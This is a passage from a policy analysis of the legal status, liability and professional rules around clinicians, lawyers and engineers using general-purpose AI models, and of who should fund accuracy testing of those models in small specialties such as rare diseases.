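The Austrian law firm DORDA reads the current rules more strictly. Its *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* argues that a chatbot that analyses symptoms or suggests diagnoses is a medical device however its maker markets it, and that a "no medical advice" disclaimer offers no protection. DORDA is right that a disclaimer can't cancel out a company's own advertising, since advertising helps define the intended purpose. The rest of its view is harder to reconcile with the regulation, which defines intended purpose by what the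 manufacturer says about the product.

OpenAI's position may also have weakened since 2023. It now sells healthcare products and publishes its models' scores on medical tests. If it advertised ordinary ChatGPT to European doctors as a diagnostic aid, it could hardly claim that the product had no medical purpose. The European Commission can decide whether a product is a medical device, and must do so if a member state makes a well-founded request. In Britain, the regulator was still examining the scope of intended purpose at a workshop in February 2026 (MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*).

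### Whether the doctor breaks the law

Petersson and colleagues call Swedish physicians' clinical use of ChatGPT "unauthorized at the regulatory level" because ChatGPT has not had a conformity assessment.

This overlooks the manufacturer's intention. The regulation requires an assessment when the manufacturer intends the software for diagnosis, and the duty falls on whoever places the device on the market or puts it into service. Recital 19 adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even in a healthcare setting, and *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* takes the same view of ChatGPT. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* is closer to Petersson and colleagues, arguing that using consumer models for clinical decisions fails to meet regulatory expectations. But the European rule it relies on applies to software that qualifies as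 a medical device, and whether these models qualify is in dispute.

The Swedish physician who asked ChatGPT about rare conditions therefore probably didn't breach the Medical Device Regulation. The physician may still have broken other rules, because the regulation leaves national healthcare law in place, and employers and data protection authorities have their own rules.

Data protection is a particular problem with rare diseases. Under European law, health data is anonymous only if re-identifying the patient would take disproportionate effort. If a disease has forty known patients, the diagnosis, age and region may be enough to identify one of them. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) describes a hypothetical specialist who, puzzled by a rare case, removes the patient's name and pastes the rest into a public chatbot. The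 combination of symptoms, test results and personal details could still reveal who the patient is.

*Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach* points out that clinicians already use medical devices outside their intended purposes, so regulators have experience to draw on. However, the manufacturer of a certified device has tested it for at least one medical use and must report serious incidents. If ordinary ChatGPT is not a device, nobody has those duties. Law for Health and Life's *Regulatory gaps in AI-powered medical chatbots* (2025) treats doctors' growing reliance on such models as a gap in regulation.

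The gap closes once somebody turns the model into a medical product. Companies already sell health applications built on language models, as Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, note. The regulation would probably treat the main cases like this:

| Situation in the EU | Medical device? | Who has the manufacturer's duties |
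|---|---|---|
| A doctor asks ordinary ChatGPT about a patient | Probably not, if OpenAI claims no medical purpose | Nobody |
| A start-up sells a diagnostic app built on a general model | Yes | The start-up |
| A hospital builds such an app for its own patients | Yes, with a partial exemption | The hospital, in reduced form |
| The hospital passes its app to a separate hospital | Yes, without the exemption | The hospital that built it |
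| A distributor sells a certified adult scan reader for use on children | Yes | The distributor, for the new purpose |

The hospital exemption could help patients with rare diseases. A hospital may build and use its own device without the full conformity assessment if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It would have little trouble showing that no such product exists for a disease with forty patients. The device must still meet the safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must document the design, publish a declaration and review its experience with the device.

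However, the hospital loses the exemption if it transfers the device to another legal entity. Twenty clinics could pool their cases to test a tool, but if they are separate legal entities, one clinic couldn't build the tool under the exemption and give it to the other nineteen.

### The American exemption for decision support

American law also starts from the maker's intended use, but Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals using medical information, such as a patient's history, and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professionals must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

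The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, without alternatives, generally fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

The European regulation has no comparable exemption. An app whose maker intends it to suggest diagnoses for individual patients is a medical device even if a doctor reviews every suggestion. That may be one reason OpenAI initially offered ChatGPT for Clinicians only in the United States.

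The American exemption depends on a doctor being able to judge the basis for the software's suggestion, and a family doctor may not be able to do this when the suggestion is a rare metabolic disease.

### The EU AI Act and American state laws

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses of AI. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models have had to document how they built and tested them, publish a summary of the training data, and tell businesses that build on the models what the models can and can't do. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce society-wide risks, such as help with weapons. OpenAI can meet all these duties without measuring how often its model is right about a rare disease.

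The rules for high-risk systems come closer to what a specialist needs, because they require the provider to make the system suitably accurate and state its accuracy in the instructions. Most AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval count as high-risk. A company that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose becomes the provider and takes on these duties. The original developer must normally give that company information and access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

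The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| EU AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
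| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as employment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The July regulation also softened the duty on organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. Cooley describes the new version as a duty on governments to support staff training in AI, so a hospital would have less to prove.

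Even in 2028, much off-label use will fall outside the high-risk rules. A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot about a patient probably doesn't turn it into a medical device, so the chatbot wouldn't become high-risk on that basis. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps courts research and interpret the law, but it doesn't cover a defence lawyer who asks ChatGPT whether a guilty plea will lead to deportation, or an engineer who asks about an old floor.

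The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't fill this gap, because they deal with catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, for example, addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, such as when a model helps someone with a biological weapon. A misdiagnosis harms one patient at a time, which is far below that scale. None of the three laws requires a developer to test its model's accuracy in any profession.

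### Who pays when someone is injured

European product liability law may reach the developer where device law doesn't. A new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, it explicitly treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. An injured patient can claim compensation for a defective product without proving the developer was careless.

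A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. OpenAI may not intend ordinary ChatGPT for diagnosis, but surveys have shown for years that doctors use it, so the company could hardly call such use unforeseeable. A doctor's mistake wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to an injured patient, and the developer can't exclude that liability by contract.

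The directive may not cover a wrong answer from a chatbot, because a recital excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. In 2021, the European Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. A developer could argue that ChatGPT's answers are also just information. An injured patient could reply that ChatGPT is software, unlike the fixed text in a newspaper, and that it malfunctioned when it produced the wrong answer.

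Proof would also be difficult. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect if, for instance, the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. This is more limited than the reversal of the burden of proof that *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* mentions. One wrong answer wouldn't prove that the model was less safe than people could expect. A high error rate on the patient's disease would be better evidence, but if nobody has measured the error rate, the developer has no results to disclose.

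The directive doesn't release doctors from their duty of care. In the German tradition that the neuro-oncology article describes, physicians are free to choose their methods but must meet the standard of a competent specialist. Nobody has yet developed such a standard for AI. A physician who uses an unfamiliar method must weigh its risks, explain them to the patient and understand the method well enough to judge whether it is safe to use. The article also recommends that physicians check whether their professional insurance covers the use of AI.

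### What the laboratories' terms leave to the user

The leading AI companies' terms place much of the responsibility on users. OpenAI's current policies require human review of automated high-stakes actions, and its October 2025 update barred tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement from a licensed professional. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review advice in fields such as healthcare and law before it reached consumers. Google's 2025 terms for businesses that build on its models excluded clinical use.

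A licensed doctor who reads ChatGPT's answer before acting on it would usually satisfy a rule that requires human review. But a medical licence covers far more than a doctor's expertise. A dermatologist who asks about a rare heart disease is still a licensed professional, although she may know little about the disease.

The companies also limit what they would pay. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI didn't guarantee accurate output, told users to check it, and capped its own liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous year, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms had a similar cap based on six months of fees. A doctor who paid $20 a month could have recovered at most $240 from OpenAI, unless local law overrode the cap. A patient who never agreed to these terms wouldn't normally be bound by them.

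### What the professions require

Professional bodies hold their members responsible. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards said in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI and should be ready to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. British doctors must work within the limits of their competence, whatever tools they use.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, also from 2024, tells lawyers to understand the abilities and limits of the AI tools they use. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read all the rest. This is sensible for 1,000 similar contracts, but it doesn't help a lawyer whose question comes up twice a year.

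In *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a defence lawyer must tell a non-citizen client if a guilty plea would clearly lead to deportation. If the law is unclear, the lawyer need only warn that the plea may carry immigration risks. If ChatGPT gives a confident but wrong answer, the lawyer may believe the law is clear and omit the warning.

The Institution of Structural Engineers compares a language model to an inexperienced graduate whose work a senior engineer has to check. The checker should already be familiar with the kind of calculation involved. In *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, the Institution adds that many countries legally require "competent persons" to carry out structural design, and asks firms to consider whether they still meet that requirement when they use AI. It also advises firms to tell clients what they use AI for.

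CIBSE, the institution for engineers who design building services such as heating and ventilation, published guidance on AI in November 2026. Traviss (2026), in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*, describes it as covering opportunities, risks and safeguards. CIBSE had asked a working group of engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from AI start-ups to develop a statement, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape future of building services*.

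RICS's professional standard for surveyors, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025), took effect on 9 March 2026. It applies when an AI output materially affects the service a client receives. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* gives the example of a lease summary that misses how an unusual break clause affects the client. Firms that produce many outputs may check a random sample, but they remain accountable for every output.

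Sampling can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a firm has AI summarise 1,000 leases, ten of the summaries contain a serious mistake, and a surveyor checks 50 at random. The sample has about a 60% chance of including none of the ten, in which case the firm would be responsible for all ten mistakes with no sign that anything was wrong.

### When designer and checker use the same model

Britain's standard for motorways and trunk roads requires an independent check of the more complex structures. The Institution of Structural Engineers takes this independence to extend to software, so the designer should record which language model was used, and the checker shouldn't use the same model or any tool built on it. This can be hard to comply with because many firms' own AI tools run on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so two tools with different names may use the same model.

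Suppose an engineer assessing a metal beam in an 1890s building calculates that it carries a stress of 95 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). The firm's AI tool identifies the beam as mild steel. London's building rules of 1909 allowed about 116 N/mm² for mild steel, so the engineer passes it. But the beam is wrought iron, for which the same rules allowed only about 77 N/mm².

A checker at another firm sends the same photographs and drawings to a different AI tool. That tool runs on the same model, so it also identifies the beam as steel. The checker repeats the calculation correctly and passes the beam too. Neither firm checked what the beam was made of. A laboratory test on a small sample of the metal would have exposed the mistake, because it doesn't depend on the model.

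The size of the problem depends on how often the two tools fail together. If each is wrong with probability e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 – e)

Suppose each tool misidentifies 5% of beams. Out of 10,000 beams, both tools will be wrong on about 25 if their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and about 500 if they always fail together (ρ = 1). With a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on about 260, roughly ten times as many as with independent tools.

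Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did on the specialist questions by Krishnan and colleagues, so avoiding a shared model is sensible but may not be enough. For an unusual structure, the checker may need a different source of evidence, such as a material test, the original drawings or an engineer who has worked on similar buildings.

### When the user cannot check the answer

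Nearly all these rules depend on a professional being able to recognise a wrong answer. Moëll and Sand Aronsson want clinicians to verify a model's output every time. In one of their hypothetical cases, experienced oncologists ask a model for ideas about a rare tumour, treat its suggestions with suspicion, and check any promising ones against the research literature, trial databases and expert opinion.

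In another case, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department asks the model about a patient with unusual chest pain. The model lists muscle pain and anxiety as the most likely causes, so the doctor delays the blood test for heart damage and diagnoses a heart attack late. A rule requiring the doctor to verify the answer might not have helped, because muscle pain is a common and plausible cause of chest pain. The oncologists knew enough to doubt the model's answer, but they also needed its help less.

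Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and two doctors each read every answer. One is a specialist and notices nine of the errors, while the other works in a different field and notices only two. Both may have complied with the same rule, but the second doctor's patients face eight uncorrected errors, compared with one for the specialist's patients.

Checking an answer sometimes takes less expertise than finding it. A family doctor may never have thought of a particular genetic disease, but once ChatGPT suggests it, a genetic test may confirm or exclude it. A lawyer can look up an appeal deadline, and an engineer can measure a beam. In such cases, a general model can help someone who couldn't have done the work alone, and the duty to verify is reasonable.

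Checking a model's answer works much less well when the model leaves something out. If ChatGPT doesn't mention a genetic disease, the doctor has no reason to order the test for it. A process engineer can check each hazard on a list, but has to think through the whole plant again to find a missing one. Advice about an old floor can also be hard to check, because an engineer may confirm that a formula is in a design guide without knowing whether it applies to that type of construction.

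Professionals facing an unfamiliar problem are usually expected to consult someone who knows the field. American lawyers may take on an unfamiliar type of case if they study it enough or work with a competent colleague. Doctors can refer the patient. In a small specialty, though, the nearest expert may be in another country or have a waiting list of several months, which may be why a doctor asks ChatGPT. If the doctor acts on an answer that nobody can check, the doctor is still responsible for the result under professional rules.

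Heavy use of AI could also make qualified checkers scarcer. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that young engineers may lose skills if AI does the work that graduates used to learn from. It suggests keeping AI tools from the most junior staff until they have shown that they understand the process. A large firm can give its graduates other projects to practise on, but engineers in a specialty with only a few old floors to work on each year have few to spare for training.

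## Who should pay for testing in small specialties

A specialty of 500 people brings in too little revenue to pay for its own test of a model, and individual practitioners can't measure the model's error rate. The model will stay untested unless somebody else pays. The strongest case is for charging AI developers, as long as they pay into a common fund and somebody else chooses the tester, but no such fund exists for AI yet.

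### Four standards for choosing a payer

In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed the best-known standard for deciding who should pay for accidental harm. He wanted to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he proposed to do this by making the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, regardless of fault. If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply also has to pay for it, that party will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

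The cheapest cost avoider depends on the precaution. If 500 engineers who ask a model about old floors each spent $420,000 measuring how often it is wrong, they would spend $210 million in total. The developer could run the same test once, so it is clearly the cheaper choice. But no test of the model would show whether a particular beam is iron or steel. An engineer who needs to know that can send a sample to a laboratory, perhaps for a few hundred dollars.

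Three other standards are common. The first is to charge whoever profits, and the second is to charge whoever knows most about the risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a 1983 analysis by the economist Steven Shavell, in which parties engaged in risky activities know more about the risks than others but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. The third is to charge whoever can spread the cost over many people, so that nobody bears a ruinous share.

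### Developers

Developers do well on most of these standards. OpenAI, for example, can test a model once for all its users, earns money from every field and can spread the cost through its prices. It also has logs of what people ask, though it seldom learns whether a patient recovered or a floor held.

The Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, wanted providers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. It proposed this for a planned European directive on AI liability, but the European Commission later withdrew the directive.

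The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes the opposite view for securities law. It argues that a broker who uses a generic AI model can probably prevent violations at lower cost than the model's developer, because the broker knows the rules and has a compliance team. This argument is good for a large firm in a well-understood field, but much weaker for a family doctor with one patient who has a rare disease, since the doctor has no team to find out how often ChatGPT is wrong about that disease.

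Cost is a more serious objection. Testing for a small field costs more than the field brings in, so users in large professions would have to cover the difference through higher prices.

A fixed testing duty would also burden small companies most. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, makes this point about audits in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* and prefers to apply existing law to harmful uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, with very high uncertainty, that even the lightest of its four levels of safety and security audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That would be a far larger share of a start-up's budget than of OpenAI's. Charging developers in proportion to their revenue would remove most of this problem.

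### Would developers block specialist questions?

Developers who had to pay for every harmful answer might stop their models from answering specialist questions. Suppose a field of 500 practitioners brings a developer $50,000 a year, and the developer expects to lose one $1 million lawsuit from that field every ten years. The lawsuits would cost $100,000 a year on average, so the developer would save money by blocking the field's questions.

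If developers were liable only for wrong answers, they would ignore the harm from refusing to answer, and patients could be worse off. Suppose doctors would diagnose 40 of 100 rare-disease patients correctly on their own and 60 with the model's help. If the developer blocked the model, 20 fewer patients would get a correct diagnosis. Those 20 would have little chance of suing over an answer the model never gave, whereas any of the 40 mistakes that remain with the model's help could lead to a claim against the developer.

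There is little direct evidence of how developers would react to strict liability. Google's 2025 terms excluded clinical use, which shows that a company may restrict a use on paper. By contrast, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in 2026, but it left clinicians responsible for every decision, so the launch is weak evidence of what it would do under strict liability.

The best way to make developers pay for tests without encouraging them to block questions about rare diseases is to keep that payment separate from any charge for wrong answers. If a developer owes a levy on its total revenue, blocking those questions saves it almost nothing. Testers can also publish refusals alongside errors. If a model answers 150 of 300 questions, all correctly, its score would be 150 right, none wrong and 150 refused, and a doctor could choose a more helpful model.

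Some refusals would do little harm. For example, the small models that ranked the right disease first for fewer than 5% of patients with ultra-rare diseases might mislead more doctors than they helped. The objection is a strong argument against strict liability for specialist answers from a model that helps on balance, but a weak one against a duty to contribute to testing.

### Firms and hospitals

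A hospital decides which models its staff may use, can keep a record of each conversation with them, and benefits from the time its doctors save. It can also add safeguards that a developer can't, such as requiring a genetic test before treatment starts.

A single hospital sees too few cases of a rare disease to measure a model's error rate. Its contract may not guarantee the model's accuracy either. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* examined five developers' terms and found that none gave the businesses using their models an enforceable assurance of quality or accuracy. If the hospital had to pay for every mistake, it might ban ChatGPT, which would push some doctors to use it on their own phones.

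Large buyers have more leverage. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) recommends that governments use procurement to demand relevant tests, independent evaluations and clear limits to liability. A national health service could refuse to buy a model unless the developer published its results for a list of rare diseases, but a single clinic that made the same demand would probably get no reply.

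### Practitioners and professional bodies

Current rules already make practitioners responsible for their work, and some insurance specialists want to keep it that way. Eileen Garczynski of EPIC Law Firm Group, an insurance broker for law firms, said that lawyers' duty of competence "cannot be outsourced to an algorithm" (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). This is a good reason to make a lawyer read the decision that a model cites. But it doesn't show that one lawyer should pay to test how often the model misreads such decisions, because every other lawyer in the field would benefit from the same test.

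A professional body can collect money from all of them and knows who the experts are. Most doctors in the AMA's survey wanted a trusted body to validate AI tools.

However, 500 members can't provide much money, and the body has interests of its own. A society of floor engineers might prefer results showing that clients still need its members. It could reduce suspicion of bias by publishing the questions it retires and letting outsiders mark some of the answers.

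Professional bodies such as CIBSE and RICS have so far concentrated on guidance, which doesn't measure a model's error rate. The US nuclear regulator published its old examination papers, which are closer to a test set. Publishing them cost little because the regulator had already paid for the questions.

### Governments

Public funding is the usual remedy when everyone can use a result but nobody wants to pay for it. A government can spread the cost over all taxpayers, and may recover some of the money if better diagnoses reduce healthcare spending. One objection is that taxpayers would be paying to improve a product that OpenAI sells at a profit.

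Many governments are creating institutions that could do this work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 30 legal or policy provisions that make a national authority responsible for evaluation. Another 23 set up safety institutes, testing programmes or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to undergo an evaluation. Few of these bodies are likely to start with small specialties, such as the treatment of a disease that has forty patients. Even the strongest evaluation duty in the United Arab Emirates is an annual outside cybersecurity review of the AI companies that supply banks.

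### Insurers

Insurers could charge engineers less for using a well-tested model, but in the past eighteen months many have prepared to stop covering AI altogether.

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by 31 July 2026 the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings, 2,369 of them already in force. One insurer can file in many states, so there are far fewer insurers than records. Under the broadest clause, a contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later injury claim arising from that estimate.

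That clause applies to general liability policies, but a structural engineer's design mistakes usually fall under professional liability insurance. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through professional liability policies too. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

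A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that the number might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. She expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would cover AI for a higher premium. Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses, argued that without them some insurers might refuse to insure risky customers at all.

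New insurance cover is at an earlier stage. Rosanes reported in August that no state-licensed product replaced the cover the exclusions remove. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, Insurance Business, 2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in the same article, has founded a company to supply insurers with the evidence they need to set a price. She has an interest in saying that insurers lack this evidence, but she is probably right.

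In EPIC's 2026 survey, 7 of 13 insurers of lawyers reported an increase in AI-related claims over the past year. The article on the survey also cites a report in which 69% of legal professionals used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. That growth in use would probably increase claims even if the models made mistakes no more often than before.

Insurers have little reason to pay for a test in a tiny field. Even if all 500 practitioners paid an extra $100 a year to insure their use of AI, the premiums would meet little more than a third of the test's cost, before the insurers paid any claims. But insurers could use results that somebody else had paid for.

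### What rewards for rare-disease medicines achieved

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 addressed a similar lack of profit in drugs for rare diseases, mainly those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies now get a tax credit of 25% of eligible research costs, pay no application fee to the FDA, and can get seven years without competition from the same drug for that disease.

Before the Orphan Drug Act, the FDA approved about two drugs a year for rare diseases. Fermaglich and Miller (2023), in *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, counted 882 first approvals for 392 diseases between 1983 and 2022, or about 22 a year. Both work for the FDA, and they attribute the increase to scientific advances as well as the Act's incentives.

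After forty years, only about 5% of rare diseases had an approved drug. Companies concentrated on a few diseases, especially cancers, which accounted for 38% of the first approvals. An "orphan" reward for AI tests would probably also lead developers to test rare cancers, which have many specialists and plenty of published cases, before a metabolic disease with forty known patients.

The European Union introduced its own version in 2000. By the end of 2017 it had authorised 142 orphan medicines for 107 conditions, according to the Technopolis Group, which helped evaluate the law. The European Commission estimated that companies developed only 18 to 24 of these because of the law, though the law also brought medicines to patients nine months sooner on average (Mezher, 2020, *European Commission reviews impact of orphan, pediatric regulations*).

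The European Commission's *Joint evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006* (2020) reports that the law cost public bodies about €24.3 billion by 2017, while companies gained a net €0.8 billion. Most of the public money went on medicines that health systems would otherwise have bought later or not at all. The Commission estimated that patients gained the equivalent of 210,000 to 440,000 years in full health. But it calculated that range by dividing the extra spending by typical costs per healthy year, not by following patients, so the estimated benefit would have doubled if the medicines had cost twice as much.

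The European law also allowed companies to claim the reward for a medicine that was unlikely to earn back its cost, however common the disease. The Commission found this route hard to apply, and no company ever used it. A testing scheme should therefore define a small specialty by counting practitioners or patients, because a developer's profit forecasts are hard to verify. A developer could still get around a headcount by dividing cardiology into fifty "small" fields, and the Commission had the same worry about companies splitting common diseases into rare ones.

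In December 2025 the EU agreed to shift the reward towards orphan medicines that meet an unmet medical need. These could get up to eleven years of exclusivity, while other orphan medicines would get nine instead of ten, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Pharma Package* (2025). In March 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the new rules to apply from 2028.

Exclusivity is the incentive that would work least well for AI. A regulator can keep a rival drug off the market for seven years, but forbidding other general-purpose models from answering questions about a rare disease would make no sense. *Key Institutional Considerations* puts the average gap between model releases at the leading laboratories at about two months, so the rewarded model would also be obsolete long before the seven years ended. Tax credits and waived fees would still work, because they pay for testing without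 granting a monopoly.

### Supervised use of rare-disease devices

The US has a separate scheme for medical devices, limited to conditions that affect no more than 8,000 Americans a year. The maker must show that the device is safe enough and will probably help, but doesn't have to prove that it works. FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market* gives a review time of 75 days, compared with 180 for ordinary approval. In return, only institutions with an ethics board may use the device, and the FDA limits profits. A maker that is allowed to profit may do so only on enough devices for 8,000 patients a year (FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption*).

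Dooms, O'Connor and colleagues (2026), in *Medical device development and innovation for rare and pediatric populations*, count 87 such devices since 1997, about three a year. There are far more orphan drugs, and the limits on profit from the devices may be one reason for the difference. The EU has only non-binding guidance for rare-disease devices, although the Commission has proposed giving them a legal status.

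*Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to two devices. The Melody heart valve entered the American market under the humanitarian device exemption and later earned full approval. The maker of Argus II, an implant that restored some sight to blind people, discontinued it, and no rule guaranteed continued support for patients who already had one. Akodad and colleagues recommend "exit insurance" for such cases.

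Both features suit AI models fairly well. A hospital could allow a model for one rare disease after a 30-case test if a committee reviewed every use and watched for the rarer errors that such a small test would miss. A developer could also keep a tested version available until someone had tested its replacement. Discontinuing a model is less serious than abandoning an implant, but a pharmacist who relies on the tested version would lose both the model and the evidence from its test.

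### Levies and pooled funds

Letting developers choose and pay their own testers encourages lenient tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could switch to another agency if they didn't like the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many risky securities.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that AI companies pay a compulsory fee, based partly on the size of the job, into a pooled fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and their pay wouldn't depend on the result. Part of the money would go into a reserve for retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The proposal covers everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks but doesn't set aside money for small specialties.

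Companies in several industries already help pay for outside scrutiny. American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. Clothing brands jointly fund safety work in factories through the International Accord, with larger brands paying more. The US government and carmakers share the cost of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and keeps its reviewers separate from its sponsors. These arrangements show that companies can fund scrutiny without choosing who carries it out, but they are weaker evidence that the scrutiny made anyone safer.

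Car crash tests come closest to what a small specialty needs. American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which tests new cars and publishes the ratings. Carmakers have redesigned cars to do better in its tests. But the institute's engineers can compare their ratings with a vast number of real crashes, and too few old floors collapse for anyone to check a test on old floors in the same way.

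A levy would not fund a full test in every field. If five million professionals each paid $20 a month for a general-purpose model, a 1% levy would raise $12 million a year. That would pay for full tests in about 85 fields at $140,000 a year each, or 30-case tests in about 850 fields at $14,000 a year each. It would make sense to start with the small tests and reserve the full ones for fields where the models pass and a mistake could kill someone. Shared contracts and methods could lower the cost further, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests for a different kind of evaluation.

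| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exclusions for generative AI in American liability policies | In force in many states, with the number of affected customers unknown |
| Harbor's insurance for AI agents | The company has raised money |
| Reform of the EU's orphan medicine rewards | Agreed in December 2025 and expected to apply from 2028 |
| Legal status for rare-disease devices in the EU | Proposed by the European Commission |
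| Accreditation of AI auditors in Kenya and Nigeria | Proposed in bills |
| Compulsory pooled fund for AI evaluation | Proposed by researchers |

### Three schemes for 500 engineers

Suppose 500 engineers worldwide assess old iron-and-concrete floors, and many of them ask the same general-purpose model for help. As in the earlier example, a 300-case test costs $240,000 to write and $15,000 to mark for each new model version. With four versions a year, the total over three years is $420,000.

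In the first scheme, the engineers' society pays. Each member owes $840 over three years if all 500 contribute. Members see the result first, but it soon reaches everyone else. If 200 engineers then leave the society because they can learn the score for free, the other 300 must pay $1,400 each. Each new version of the model costs another $15,000 to test, and once the members stop paying, engineers may keep relying on an older model's score.

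The second scheme copies the Orphan Drug Act. The developer pays for the test and receives a 25% tax credit, worth $105,000. The developer earns only $7,500 from the 25 customers the test attracts, so it still loses $307,500. For it to break even, taxpayers would have to cover about 98% of the cost through the credit. The developer also learns the result first and could hide a bad one, unless publication is a condition of the credit. It has no reason to retest when it releases a new version, unless the credit depends on that too.

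In the third scheme, a levy fund pays for the test. The cost for all three years is about eight cents for each of the five million subscriptions. The fund hires around 20 of the engineers to write and mark the test, publishes the result and can reuse the same cases on rival models. Testing three developers' models would cost $780,000, compared with $1.26 million if each developer commissioned its own test.

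The fund could also save money on updates by running the full test once a year and checking the other versions on 30 randomly chosen cases, at $1,500 per check. This would reduce the three-year cost for one model from $420,000 to $298,500. The short check would almost certainly catch a version that was wrong 10% of the time, but it would miss one that was wrong 2% of the time more often than not. The fund might decide that running the full test on every version is worth the money when lives depend on the work.

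| Scheme | Who pays | Who learns the result | What happens after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional society | The engineers | Members first, then everyone | Retesting stops if members stop paying |
| Tax credit | The developer and taxpayers | The developer, and others only if it must publish | The developer retests only if the credit requires it |
| Levy fund | All developers, and their customers through prices | Everyone | The fund retests from its reserve |

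The levy does best in this example, but it needs a law to make developers pay and a committee to decide which fields come first. The committee might favour large or popular fields, much as drug companies favoured cancers. Usage logs would help it choose, as would a rule reserving part of the money for fields below a fixed headcount.
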